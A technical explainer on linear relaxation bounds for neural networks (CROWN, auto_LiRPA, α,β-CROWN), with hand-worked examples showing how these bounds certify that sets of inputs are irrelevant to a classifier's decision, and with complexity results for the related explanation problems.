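# Linear relaxation bounds for neural networks and their use in certifying that inputs are irrelevant

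## What it means to certify that an input is irrelevant

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the fields of a loan application, and assigns it to one of several classes. People who rely on such a classifier often want to know which of the numbers mattered to a decision. Popular tools give importance scores, which usually come without a guarantee. Other methods prove that the decision would have stayed the same however some of the numbers had varied within stated limits, and so certify those numbers as irrelevant to the decision. The proofs rely on bounds on the network's output that hold over a whole region of possible inputs. One way to get such bounds is linear relaxation based perturbation analysis (LiRPA), which encloses the output between two linear functions of the input.

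How much a certificate is worth depends on what "irrelevant" means in it, and researchers use the word for at least four different claims.

A point is the whole list of numbers given to the network, and an input is one number in that list. The network computes a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. A margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class, so a network with ten classes has nine margins at each point, and the prediction stays the same as long as all nine are positive. The perturbation domain is the set of altered points over which a claim must hold. It is usually a box, which contains every point whose inputs each lie within some distance ε of their original values.

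A verifier is a program that takes a network, a perturbation domain and a claim, such as that every margin stays positive, and tries to prove the claim. It is sound if it never certifies a false claim. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the claim or finds a counterexample for every query. A counterexample, or adversarial example, is an altered point where the decision changes. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes fails to settle a query, but its proofs are still valid.

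### Free sets and explanations

Take a point v and a set F of its inputs. Let the inputs in F vary over the perturbation domain, all at once and in any combination, while the others keep their values in v. If every margin stays positive, F is a free set. In symbols, with g for a margin, F is free when

min { g(x) : x in the perturbation domain, and x_i = v_i for every input i outside F } > 0

for each rival class. The inputs outside F then form an abductive explanation: fixing them guarantees the decision, whatever the rest do within the domain. Other papers write "sufficient reason" or "robust explanation" for the same thing.

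Every subset of a free set is free, because the minimum then runs over fewer points. Equivalently, adding inputs to an explanation gives another explanation. The set of all inputs is therefore always an explanation, but a useless one. People want an explanation without unnecessary inputs. An explanation is minimal if removing any input leaves a set that is no longer an explanation. A minimum explanation has the fewest inputs of any explanation. Every minimum explanation is minimal, but a minimal explanation can have many more inputs than a minimum one.

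The notion came to neural networks from logic. Abduction means reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would explain it. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) took the prediction as the observation and statements of the form "input i has the value v_i" as the hypotheses. They encoded the network as constraints and used a solver to check whether a subset of the hypotheses entails the prediction. Their procedure starts with all the hypotheses, tries removing each in turn, and leaves it out if the rest still entail the prediction. One query per input is enough to find a minimal explanation, meaning one from which no hypothesis can be dropped, but finding the smallest possible explanation can take exponentially many queries. Shih, Choi and Darwiche had already computed explanations with guarantees for Bayesian network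 classifiers by compiling the classifier into another form, which can be exponentially large.

In that original version, the free inputs range over every value they could take. Checking this was practical only for small networks. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, put the limit at around 20 ReLU units, each of which outputs max(0, z) for an incoming value z. They proposed keeping the free inputs within a chosen distance of the original point, which turns each query into a standard robustness question that existing verifiers can handle.

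Their running example shows how much the restriction changes the explanation. A classifier of three real numbers outputs 1 when 0 < x1 < 2 and 4·x1 ≥ x2 + x3, and the point to explain is (1, 1, 1). With no limit on distance, changing any one input can flip the decision, so the only explanation contains all three. If the inputs can change by a total of at most 1, fixing x1 at 1 is enough, because x2 + x3 cannot exceed 3, which is below 4.

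Huang and Marques-Silva tried this on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units, using the complete verifier Marabou. One explanation cost five queries, and a distance of 0.1 took longer than 0.05. If a query runs out of time, their procedure fixes the input in question. The result is still a valid explanation, though perhaps no longer a minimal one. (They apply "sound" and "complete" to the search for adversarial examples. A tool that is complete in their sense misses no adversarial example, which is what a verification paper would call sound.)

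A survey, *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), had already sketched a version of this idea that limits how many inputs may change, and *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) credits the distance-restricted idea to Wu and colleagues as well. A later overview, *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), notes that the explanation is no longer guaranteed to hold over the whole input space, but that off-the-shelf robustness tools can be used to find it.

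### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two classes, three inputs and two ReLU units, whose margin is

g = ReLU(x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1) − ReLU(x2 − x3) + 1.2.

The point to explain is (0, 0, 0), and each input may range over [−1, 1]. At this point the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, so the margin is 2.2. The table gives the true minimum of the margin for each set of freed inputs.

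| Inputs that vary | Lowest margin | Where (x1, x2, x3) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.2 | (0, 0, 0) |
| x1 | 1.2 | (−1, 0, 0) |
| x2 | 1.7 | (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0) |
| x3 | 1.2 | (0, 0, −1) |
| x1, x2 | 0.7 | (−1, 1, 0) |
| x2, x3 | 0.7 | (0, 1, −1) |
| x1, x3 | 0.2 | (−1, 0, −1) |
| x1, x2, x3 | −0.3 | (−1, 1, −1) |

In the last row, the first unit receives −1 + 0.5 + 1 = 0.5 and the second receives 1 + 1 = 2. The margin is therefore 0.5 − 2 + 1.2 = −0.3, which flips the decision.

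So any two inputs can vary together, but not all three. That gives three minimal explanations: {x1}, {x2} and {x3}. All three are also minimum explanations, so size does not distinguish them. Which one a procedure returns depends on its traversal order, the order in which it tests the inputs. If it tests x1, then x2, then x3, the first two can vary and the third must stay fixed, so it returns {x3}. The reverse order gives {x1}.

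This is normal for explanations of this kind. In Ignatiev and colleagues' first example, a rule outputs 2 only if two integers are both zero or less. At the point (3, 2) it has two minimal explanations, since either positive integer is enough to determine the output. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove that a function of n yes-or-no inputs can have on the order of 2^n/√n minimal explanations for a single decision. For example, if 20 voters all say yes and 10 yes votes carry the motion, any 10 of them explain the outcome, and there are 184,756 ways to choose 10.

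### Four claims that are easy to confuse

**The input is harmless when it alone varies.** All three inputs of the example network pass this test, with minimum margins of 1.2, 1.7 and 1.2, but this does not show that they can all vary together. Varying x1, x2 and x3 separately can reduce the margin by up to 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0. The initial margin of 2.2 is larger than the sum of any two of these reductions, but smaller than the sum of all three, which is 2.5.

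The single-input losses add up in this network, but they do not in every network, so tracking them is not enough to certify that inputs are jointly irrelevant. For example, suppose the margin is 1 − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), with the same ranges. If either input varies alone, the ReLU unit stays at 0 and the margin stays at 1. Setting both inputs to 1 lowers the margin to −1, which flips the decision even though the single-input tests show no effect.

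Passing the single-input test shows only that at least one minimal explanation omits the input; others may include it. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) proves that an input belongs to every minimal explanation exactly when changing it alone can flip the decision. If changing the input alone cannot flip the decision, all the other inputs together form an explanation, and reducing that explanation until it is minimal gives one without the input.

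**The input belongs to a particular free set.** Knowing that an input belongs to *some* free set adds nothing to testing that input alone, because every subset of a free set is free. Knowing the particular set adds information about its inputs jointly. For example, a certificate for {x1, x2} covers every combination of values of x1 and x2, but only while x3 stays at 0.

That condition is easy to forget when reading an explanation. Suppose x1 were a loan applicant's age. For the same decision, the same procedure can return either {x3} or age alone, depending on the traversal order. Both explanations are correct, but neither shows that the network ignores age. A lender could still present {x3}, which leaves age out, as evidence that age played no part in the decision.

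**The input appears in no minimal explanation.** The lender would need this claim for that decision. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, call an input necessary if it occurs in all minimal explanations, relevant if it occurs in at least one, and irrelevant if it occurs in none. Equivalently, an input is irrelevant if it can join any free set without spoiling it. Deciding whether an input is relevant is the feature relevancy problem, which they study partly to find out whether a sensitive input can occur in an explanation. In the example network, each input spoils the free set made of the other two, so all three are relevant and none is necessary.

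The claim holds when the ranges are widened to [−1.3, 1.3]. The minimum is then 0.25 for both {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}, but it falls to −0.1 for {x1, x3}. The minimal explanations are {x1} and {x3}, and neither contains x2.

**The input has no influence anywhere in a region.** This means that any two points in the region that differ only in this input receive the same decision, regardless of the original point. In the widened example, x2 fails this test, although it appears in no minimal explanation at (0, 0, 0). At (−1.3, 0, −1.3) the margin is −0.1, and moving x2 to −1.3 raises it to 1.2, which changes the decision. An input can therefore be irrelevant to the decision at one point, in the strongest sense available for a single decision, and still affect the decision at a neighbouring point.

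Capdevielle and Cifuentes show that an input has no influence anywhere in a region if and only if it is irrelevant at every point there, meaning that it appears in no minimal explanation when the region is the set of allowed values. A single point can have several minimal explanations, but Bassan and colleagues prove that a non-constant function has exactly one minimal set of inputs that is sufficient at every point, and that the inputs outside it are the ones without influence. Fairness certifiers test claims of this kind when they check whether a protected attribute could ever change an outcome.

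For a single decision, the answer also depends on the perturbation domain, and an input can become relevant and then irrelevant again as the domain grows. If each input of the example network ranges over [−ε, ε], with ε no greater than 1, the lowest margin when all inputs vary is 2.2 − 2.5·ε. Below ε = 0.88 the whole box is safe, so the empty set is an explanation and every input is irrelevant. At ε = 1 every input is relevant. At ε = 1.3 x2 is irrelevant again, because x1 and x3 can now flip the decision without it. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that a set of inputs able to flip the decision at one distance can still do so at any larger distance. However, the number of minimal explanations can decrease as the distance grows, contrary to what they state. The example network has three at ε = 1 and two at ε = 1.3, and the number falls from two to one in their own two-input counterexample to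 a related claim.

### How hard the questions are

Even checking whether a given set is free is hard in the worst case. Deciding whether a counterexample exists for a ReLU network is NP-complete, so a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time on every network. Certifying that no counterexample exists is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete.

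Katz and colleagues announced the NP-completeness result in 2017. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found gaps in both halves of the proof and repaired them. To show that the problem is in NP, they guess whether each ReLU unit's input is positive. Once this pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming solves the problem in polynomial time. The difficulty comes from the number of possible patterns, which doubles with each added unit. If the number of ReLU units is bounded, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

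The other half of the proof encodes a logical formula in a network so that a counterexample exists exactly when some true-or-false assignment satisfies the formula. The difficulty is forcing real-valued inputs to behave like truth values, which the original construction failed to do. The repaired construction uses two ReLU units to compute |x − 1/2| − 1/2 (up to sign conventions), which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

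*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that verification remains NP-complete even for ReLU networks only four units wide, over convex regions such as boxes. These networks have just four inputs, so having few inputs doesn't make verification easy if the network is deep.

The four claims about irrelevance inherit this difficulty in different degrees. Bassan and colleagues collect and extend the results for ReLU networks with yes-or-no inputs:

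| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Can changing this input alone flip the decision? | polynomial time |
| Is this set of inputs free? | coNP-complete |
| Is there an explanation with at most k inputs? | Σ2P-complete |
| Is this input in no minimal explanation? | Π2P-complete |
| Is this input without influence at every point? | coNP-complete |

The first row is easy only because a yes-or-no input has a single alternative value to try. Bassan and colleagues note that this question becomes NP-complete too when inputs are continuous. They argue, more briefly, that the results in the next three rows also hold for continuous inputs. Limiting how far inputs can move doesn't make these problems easier in general, since a box wide enough to cover all the allowed values is the same as no limit.

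Σ2P and Π2P are one level above NP and coNP. Problems at this level can remain hard even with a perfect verifier that answers every query instantly. Relevancy is at this level because it asks about all possible explanations, of which there may be exponentially many, and checking any one of them is already a verification problem. Huang and colleagues give practical algorithms for relevancy for two families of classifier other than neural networks. For neural networks, they prove only that the problem is no harder than this level.

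Proving that an input has no influence anywhere is easier, in this formal sense, than proving that it is irrelevant to one particular decision, because the first proof involves a single verification question, though a large one.

A free set is much easier to obtain. It needs one successful proof, which a sound verifier can provide even if it fails on many other queries. Testing inputs one at a time takes at most one query per input, and some methods certify many inputs from a single set of bounds. If a query goes unanswered, the input stays in the explanation, which may then be larger than necessary, but the guarantee for the other inputs is unaffected.

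## CROWN worked by hand: how linear bounds pass through a network

To certify that a set of inputs is free, a verifier must prove that every margin stays positive as those inputs vary. Finding a margin's exact minimum can take too long, so fast verifiers compute a lower bound, a number that the margin never falls below. If every margin's lower bound is positive, the set is free. If any lower bound is zero or negative, the result is inconclusive, because that margin may still be positive everywhere.

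### What intervals lose

The cheapest lower bound comes from interval propagation, which replaces each number in the network with a range of possible values. Write z1 and z2 for the values that enter the two ReLU units of the example network:

z1 = x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, z2 = x2 − x3, g = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + 1.2

If every input lies in [−1, 1], then z1 lies in [−0.5, 2.5] and z2 in [−2, 2]. The units output values in [0, 2.5] and [0, 2]. Taking the worst end of each range gives a lower bound of 0 − 2 + 1.2 = −0.8 on the margin.

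The true minimum is −0.3. The interval bound is looser because x2 feeds both units. ReLU(z2) reaches 2 only when x2 = 1 and x3 = −1, and with x2 = 1 the other unit outputs at least 0.5. Interval propagation treats each unit as if it had its own copy of x2. Similarly, x − x is always 0, but for x in [−1, 1] interval propagation gives [−2, 2].

Linear bounds avoid much of this loss because terms in the same input can cancel. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a leading verifier, gives this cancellation as the reason linear bounds are much tighter than intervals.

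### Two lines around a ReLU

A weighted sum is already linear, so in a ReLU network only the ReLU units need a relaxation, meaning simpler bounds that enclose the function over a known range. Suppose the value z entering a unit lies between l and u. If u ≤ 0, the unit always outputs 0. If l ≥ 0, it always outputs z. In both cases the unit is linear over the range, so its bounds are exact. If l < 0 < u, the unit is called an unstable neuron, and its graph is flat up to z = 0 and then rises with slope 1.

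For the upper line, join the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph is convex, so it never rises above this line:

ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

For the lower line, take any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1:

ReLU(z) ≥ α·z

This holds because α·z is at most z when z is positive, and at most 0 when z is negative.

Every such α gives a valid bound, but some give tighter bounds than others. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which uses the slope that leaves the smallest area between the lower line and the graph. That area is (1 − α)·u²/2 to the right of zero plus α·l²/2 to the left. It changes linearly with α, so it is smallest at α = 1 if u is larger than |l| and at α = 0 if u is smaller. In a tie, both give the same area, and CROWN uses α = 1.

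CROWN was one of several similar methods from about the same time. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) constructs a convex set containing every output that a network can produce under a limited perturbation. If the prediction is the same throughout this set, no adversarial example exists. DeepPoly, introduced in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), uses the same upper line and area rule as CROWN, but takes slope 0 when the areas are equal.

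Together, the lines 0 and z would match the graph exactly from below. Singh and colleagues keep only one because the number of constraints could otherwise become very large as the analysis moves through the network.

Choosing slopes adaptively gives a moderate gain. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. On an image classifier with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN raised the average certified distance per pixel from Fast-Lin's 0.00134 to 0.00169, but took 17 seconds instead of 9.

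### Substituting backwards

To bound the margin from below, we replace each ReLU in its formula with one of its two lines, chosen by the sign of the ReLU's coefficient. The margin contains +ReLU(z1), so we use the lower line for z1. It also contains −ReLU(z2), so we use the upper line for z2, because subtracting too much cannot push the result above the true margin.

For z1 the range is [−0.5, 2.5]. Since 2.5 is larger than 0.5, the slope is 1 and the lower line is z1 itself. For z2 the range is [−2, 2], and the upper line is 2·(z2 + 2)/4 = 0.5·z2 + 1. Therefore

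g ≥ z1 − (0.5·z2 + 1) + 1.2 = z1 − 0.5·z2 + 0.2

Now write z1 and z2 in terms of the inputs:

g ≥ (x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1) − 0.5·(x2 − x3) + 0.2 = x1 + 0·x2 + 0.5·x3 + 1.2

This holds at every point of the box. The right-hand side has its minimum, −0.3, when x1 and x3 are both −1. The lower bound from intervals was −0.8.

Here the bound equals the true minimum, partly by luck. The margin is lowest at (−1, 1, −1), where z1 = 0.5 and z2 = 2. The lower line for z1 is exact at every positive value, and the upper line for z2 is exact at both ends of its range, so the relaxation adds no error at that point. At (0, 0, 0) the true margin is 2.2, but the linear bound is only 1.2.

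An upper bound on the margin comes from the same procedure with the lines swapped. A lower bound is enough for certifying a decision.

### From a linear bound to a number

The last step, concretisation, finds the minimum of the linear bound over the perturbation domain. For a box this is easy, because each input can move independently to whichever end lowers the bound. If the bound is a_1·x_1 + … + a_n·x_n + b and each input can move by up to ε from its value in v, the minimum is

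a·v + b − ε·(|a_1| + … + |a_n|)

where a·v is the sum of the products a_i·v_i. In the example this is 0 + 1.2 − (1 + 0 + 0.5) = −0.3.

Other domains limit the inputs' combined change. For every p-norm ball with p at least 1, Zhang and colleagues replace the sum of absolute coefficients with their q-norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For Euclidean distance, p and q are both 2. The coefficients 1, 0 and 0.5 have Euclidean length √1.25, or about 1.12, so the minimum within distance 1 is about 0.08. If the absolute changes can add up to at most 1, the q-norm is the largest absolute coefficient, which is 1, so the minimum is 0.2.

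Both domains lie inside the box, so the linear bound is valid on them too. All three inputs can therefore vary together within a Euclidean distance of 1 without changing the decision, though not within the whole box.

Another domain lets at most m inputs change, each by up to ε, without specifying which. The worst choice is to change the m inputs with the largest |a_i|, so concretisation subtracts only those m terms. A positive result proves that every set of m inputs is free, which would otherwise take a separate proof for each set. For m = 1 the example gives 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, so each input is free by itself. Every pair is also free, but the linear bound is too loose to prove this and gives −0.3 for m = 2.

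To find the largest ε at which a decision can be certified, Zhang and colleagues use binary search. They recompute all the bounds for each ε they try, because the ranges of z1 and z2 depend on ε and the lines depend on those ranges. In the example, the linear bound for any ε up to 1 is x1 + 0.5·x3 + 2.2 − ε, and its minimum is 2.2 − 2.5·ε. The search converges to ε = 0.88, where this minimum reaches zero. This is also the true limit. Interval propagation certifies the decision only up to about ε = 0.63.

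### What the coefficients mean

An input with coefficient a_i can lower the linear bound by at most |a_i| times the distance it is allowed to move. In the example, x1 can lower the bound by 1, x3 by 0.5, and x2 not at all. An input that stays fixed cannot lower it.

The same linear bound can therefore be used to check many sets of inputs. With x3 fixed at 0, the bound becomes x1 + 1.2, which is at least 0.2, so {x1, x2} is free. With x1 fixed instead, the minimum is 0.7, so {x2, x3} is free. The explanation system FAME builds on this calculation of how much freeing each input lowers the bound.

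Reusing the whole-box bound in this way is sound but looser than necessary. When fewer inputs vary, z1 and z2 have narrower ranges, and recomputing the lines for those ranges gives a tighter bound. The next table compares the minimum margins from each approach.

| Inputs that vary | True minimum | Linear, recomputed | Linear, whole-box bound reused | Intervals, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
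| x2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| x3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| x1, x2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| x2, x3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| x1, x3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| x1, x2, x3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

Recomputed linear bounds certify all three pairs, while the whole-box bound does not certify {x1, x3} and intervals do not certify {x2, x3}. For {x1, x3}, fixing x2 at 0 makes z1 = x1 + 1 nonnegative and restricts z2 = −x3 to [−1, 1]. The new bound is x1 + 0.5·x3 + 1.7, which has a minimum of 0.2.

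The network depends on x2 even though x2 has a zero coefficient in the linear bound. With x1 and x3 fixed at −1, the margin is 1.2 at x2 = −1, 0.2 at x2 = 0 and −0.3 at x2 = 1, while the bound stays at −0.3. The decision flips between x2 = 0 and x2 = 1.

The coefficient is zero because x2 contributes +0.5 through z1 and −0.5 through the upper line for z2, and these happen to cancel. The constant instead accounts for how much x2 can lower the margin. The true margin at (0, 0, 0) is 2.2 and the constant is 1.2, so the relaxation subtracts 1.0 even when no input has changed.

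Because x2 has a zero coefficient in the whole-box bound, freeing it doesn't lower the bound's minimum. So if the bound certifies a set of inputs, it also certifies that set with x2 added. For example, it certifies {x3} and therefore {x2, x3}. Certification still requires a positive minimum, and the minimum isn't positive when x1 and x3 are both free.

Bounds on derivatives come closer to showing that a network ignores an input. If the derivative of the margin with respect to x2 were zero throughout the box, changing x2 would not change the margin there. In the example, this derivative ranges from −1 to 0.5. Li and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN bounds derivatives by extending the network with the steps that compute them and then bounding the extended network as usual.

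### Deeper networks

With more layers, the values entering a unit are weighted sums of ReLU outputs from the layer before. Each round of backward substitution replaces one layer of ReLU units with lines, rewrites the result in terms of the previous layer's outputs, and adds up the coefficients of each output. The sign of each total determines which line replaces that output in the next round. The procedure ends when only the inputs remain.

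CROWN also needs a range [l, u] for each unit before it can choose that unit's lines. For the first layer, the ranges follow directly from the box. For a later layer, CROWN treats the value entering each unit as if it were the network's output and runs a separate backward substitution from there. These substitutions take most of the time. For m layers of n neurons and n outputs, Zhang and colleagues give a total amount of computation proportional to m²·n³. They report that a network with over 10,000 neurons takes about a minute on a single processor core.

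It also helps to subtract the rival's score before bounding, rather than bound the two scores separately. In an example network from Singh and colleagues, the two outputs are p + q + 1 and q, where p and q are ReLU outputs. The first output can be as low as 1 and the second has an upper bound of 2, so separate bounds don't show which is larger. Subtracting first cancels q and leaves p + 1, which is at least 1. Zhang and colleagues build the subtraction into the weights of the last layer.

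A network with two hidden layers shows how much a linear bound can still lose. It comes from Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. The inputs are x1 in [−2, 2] and x2 in [−1, 3]. With p1 and p2 for the outputs of the first hidden layer, the network computes

p1 = ReLU(2·x1 + x2), p2 = ReLU(−3·x1 + 4·x2)

q1 = 4·p1 − 2·p2, q2 = 2·p1 + p2

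output = −2·ReLU(q1) + ReLU(q2)

Interval arithmetic gives [−5, 7] and [−10, 18] for the values entering the first layer, and [−36, 28] and [0, 32] for q1 and q2. Since q2 is never negative, ReLU(q2) is q2.

The coefficient of ReLU(q1) is negative, so it needs the upper line, 0.4375·q1 + 15.75. That gives

output ≥ −0.875·q1 + q2 − 31.5 = −1.5·p1 + 2.75·p2 − 31.5

In the next round, p1 has a negative coefficient and needs its upper line, while p2 has a positive coefficient and needs a lower line. Xu and colleagues use slope 0 for the lower line throughout this example. The result is −1.75·x1 − 0.875·x2 − 35.875, with a minimum of −42.

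Interval propagation gives a lower bound of −56. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives the same network's exact minimum as −33. The linear bound of −42 therefore removes 14 of the 23 units of error in the interval bound.

CROWN's area rule would have given a looser bound here. The value entering p2 ranges over [−10, 18], so the rule gives slope 1. With everything else unchanged, the lower bound falls to −66, which is looser than the interval bound. The best slope for p2 in this calculation is about 0.08, which gives −40.7. In the three-input example, slope 1 was better for z1 than slope 0. It gave −0.3, while slope 0 would have given −0.8, no better than the interval bound.

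Minimising the area at one unit is therefore only a rule of thumb for getting a tight bound at the output. With slope 0, the two lines stay inside the rectangle that interval propagation uses, so the resulting bound is at least as tight as the one interval propagation gives with the same ranges. α,β-CROWN instead optimises the slopes for the bound it is computing.

### From layered networks to any computation graph

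The early methods covered plain layered networks, and researchers had to rederive the bounds for each new architecture. Xu and colleagues automated this in a library, auto_LiRPA, much as deep learning frameworks had automated gradient calculation. The library works on a computation graph, in which each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, and edges carry results from one operation to the next.

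Each operation needs a rule for bounding it. In backward mode, the rule takes the coefficients on the operation's output and returns coefficients on its inputs, plus a constant. For a weighted sum, the rule multiplies the coefficients by the weights and is exact. For a ReLU, it selects a line by sign, as above. (The appendix of the paper gives slope 1 for a ReLU that never receives a positive value. The correct slope is 0.)

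Other operations need different lines. The tanh function curves downwards for positive inputs, so over a positive range the chord between its ends lies below it and any tangent lies above it. Over a negative range, the chord lies above it and any tangent lies below it. If the range contains zero, CROWN usually bounds the function above and below with lines that each meet the curve at one end of the range and are tangent to it elsewhere.

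Multiplying two varying quantities x and y, as the attention layers of a transformer do, calls for a bound in both. Suppose x is at least l_x and y at least l_y. Then (x − l_x)·(y − l_y) cannot be negative, and expanding the product gives

x·y ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y

which is linear in x and y. The other ends of the ranges give three similar inequalities.

The backward algorithm starts with a coefficient of 1 on the output node and 0 everywhere else. It takes one node at a time, uses the rule to pass the node's coefficients to its inputs, and sets the node's own coefficients to 0. It processes a node only after every node that uses its result. If several later operations use the result, the algorithm adds up their contributions before choosing lines for that node. Contributions of +1 and −1 from two branches therefore cancel completely, whereas choosing separate lines for each branch would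 leave an error.

Xu and colleagues prove that the final bound is sound, meaning it holds at every point of the perturbation domain. The proof starts from the trivial inequality that the output is at least itself. Each step of the algorithm replaces a term on the lower side with something no larger, so the inequality stays true. Every node other than the inputs is processed exactly once, so at the end only the inputs and a constant remain on that side. The proof assumes that each operation's rule is valid and that the ranges used by the rules are valid too.

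Forward mode works from the inputs to the output, giving every node a lower and an upper linear function of the inputs. It is simpler than backward mode but often looser. In the two-layer example, it gives −56, the same as intervals, while backward mode gives −42 with the same lines available. The difference comes from p1, which contributes −3.5 to the output through q1 and +2 through q2. Backward mode adds these to get −1.5 and then applies one line. Forward mode bounds q1 and q2 separately, using the upper line of p1 in one and the lower line in the other, so the two contributions never offset each other.

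The modes differ greatly in how much computation they need. The next table measures this in ordinary passes through the network, ignoring constant factors. The last column gives the figures for an image classifier with 784 pixels, 10 classes and 10,000 neurons.

| Method | Cost grows with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals throughout | nothing: a constant number of passes | 1 |
| Backward for the outputs, intervals for the inner ranges | number of outputs | 10 |
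| Forward throughout | number of inputs that vary | 784 |
| Backward for every neuron, as in CROWN | number of neurons that need a range | 10,000 |

A common compromise is to compute the inner ranges with a fast method and use backward mode only for the final bound. According to Xu and colleagues, using intervals for the inner ranges is usually the most efficient choice for classifiers. Using forward mode for them instead takes more computation but gives tighter bounds. The amount of computation depends on how many inputs vary, so forward mode could be fast for testing whether a small set of pixels is free.

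### Replacing words

The algorithm uses the perturbation domain to find the inner ranges and to turn the linear bound into a number. Xu and colleagues therefore also applied it to text, where inputs do not vary continuously. Their domain allows up to δ words of a sentence to change, each to a synonym from a fixed list. The network represents each word by a vector, so the linear bound is a constant plus a separate term for each word.

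Dynamic programming finds the minimum by building it up from smaller cases. Let L(i, j) be the lowest value of the constant plus the first i terms when exactly j of the first i words have changed. If word i is unchanged, the lowest value is L(i − 1, j) plus its original term. If word i is replaced, the lowest value is L(i − 1, j − 1) plus the lowest term among its synonyms. L(i, j) is the smaller of these two values. After the last word, the lower bound is the smallest L(i, j) over all j up to δ.

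The terms are independent, so picking the δ words whose replacement lowers the bound most gives the same answer. If replacing each of three words can lower the bound by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 respectively, replacing two of them can lower it by at most 0.7. Allowing at most δ words to change is the word version of allowing at most m inputs to change.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on small networks that classify sentences as positive or negative. For a transformer trained in the ordinary way, the table gives the percentage of test sentences that the network classified correctly and that each method certified.

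| Method | One word changed | Up to six words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Forward | 60.6 | 35.0 |
| Forward for inner ranges, backward for outputs | 65.0 | 38.7 |

The transformer's accuracy on unchanged sentences was 82.0%, so the best method certified most of the correct predictions against a single change. For an LSTM, an older type of language network, no method certified even 1% of sentences after ordinary training.

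After Xu and colleagues trained both networks to keep interval bounds tight, they could certify about 76% of sentences against six changes. Ordinary accuracy fell by about four percentage points for the transformer and five for the LSTM. How much a bound can certify therefore depends on the network as well as the method.

A certificate of this kind covers only the listed synonyms. It doesn't show that a word is irrelevant in a broader sense, since replacing "good" with "decent" is a much weaker test than replacing it with "bad".

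### What the library supports now

The auto_LiRPA documentation lists backward and forward modes, interval bounds, and combinations of these. It also lists later refinements, such as optimised slopes, constraints from splitting a problem into cases, and exact formulations for a general-purpose solver. Users write their network as an ordinary PyTorch model, and the library derives the bounds.

Li and colleagues report that in 2026 α,β-CROWN, which is built on the library, could handle operations including convolutions, matrix products, division, exponentials, trigonometric functions, maximum and minimum, softmax, and activation functions such as ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and GELU. These are enough for standard image classifiers and transformers.

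Users can add any other operation by defining its calculation and then writing a class with its bounding rules, as auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators* explains. The soundness theorem covers the new operation only if those rules are valid.

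## α,β-CROWN: tighter bounds, branching and how far they can be trusted

CROWN sets the slope of each lower line by a fixed rule, and if the resulting bound is negative, it cannot settle the query. The verifier α,β-CROWN starts from the same bounds but adjusts the slopes to tighten each bound it computes. If the result is still negative, it splits the problem into cases. In exact arithmetic and with enough time, splitting settles any query about a ReLU network.

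### Optimising the slopes

The function g(z) = ReLU(z) − z shows what a fixed rule can cost. It equals 0 when z is positive and −z when z is negative, so its minimum is 0. Replacing ReLU(z) with the lower line α·z gives

g(z) ≥ (α − 1)·z

Suppose we want a lower bound on ReLU(z) − z, where z ranges over [−1, 0.9]. The negative side of the interval is longer, so CROWN's area rule sets the slope of the ReLU's lower bound to 0. The bound on the whole expression is then −z, which falls to −0.9 at z = 0.9. With slope 1, the bound is 0 everywhere, which is the true minimum.

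If the range widens to [−1, 1.1], the positive side is longer, so the rule gives slope 1 and the lower bound is 0. The larger domain has the better bound, even though a function's true minimum can never rise when its domain grows. If the margin were g + 0.5, CROWN would certify the larger range but fail on the smaller one inside it. So when CROWN fails to certify a set of inputs as free, freeing one more input can occasionally make the proof succeed. A bound proved on the larger domain also holds on the smaller one, so a verifier can avoid this anomaly by reusing that bound.

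*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced α-CROWN, which treats the slopes as variables. In the example, the lower bound on [−1, 0.9] is −0.9·(1 − α), which rises to 0 as α goes to 1. A real network has a slope for every unstable neuron. α-CROWN computes how the bound changes with each slope, moves all the slopes a little in the direction that raises the bound, and resets any that leave [0, 1] to the nearest endpoint. Every setting along the way gives a valid bound, so the procedure can stop at any time.

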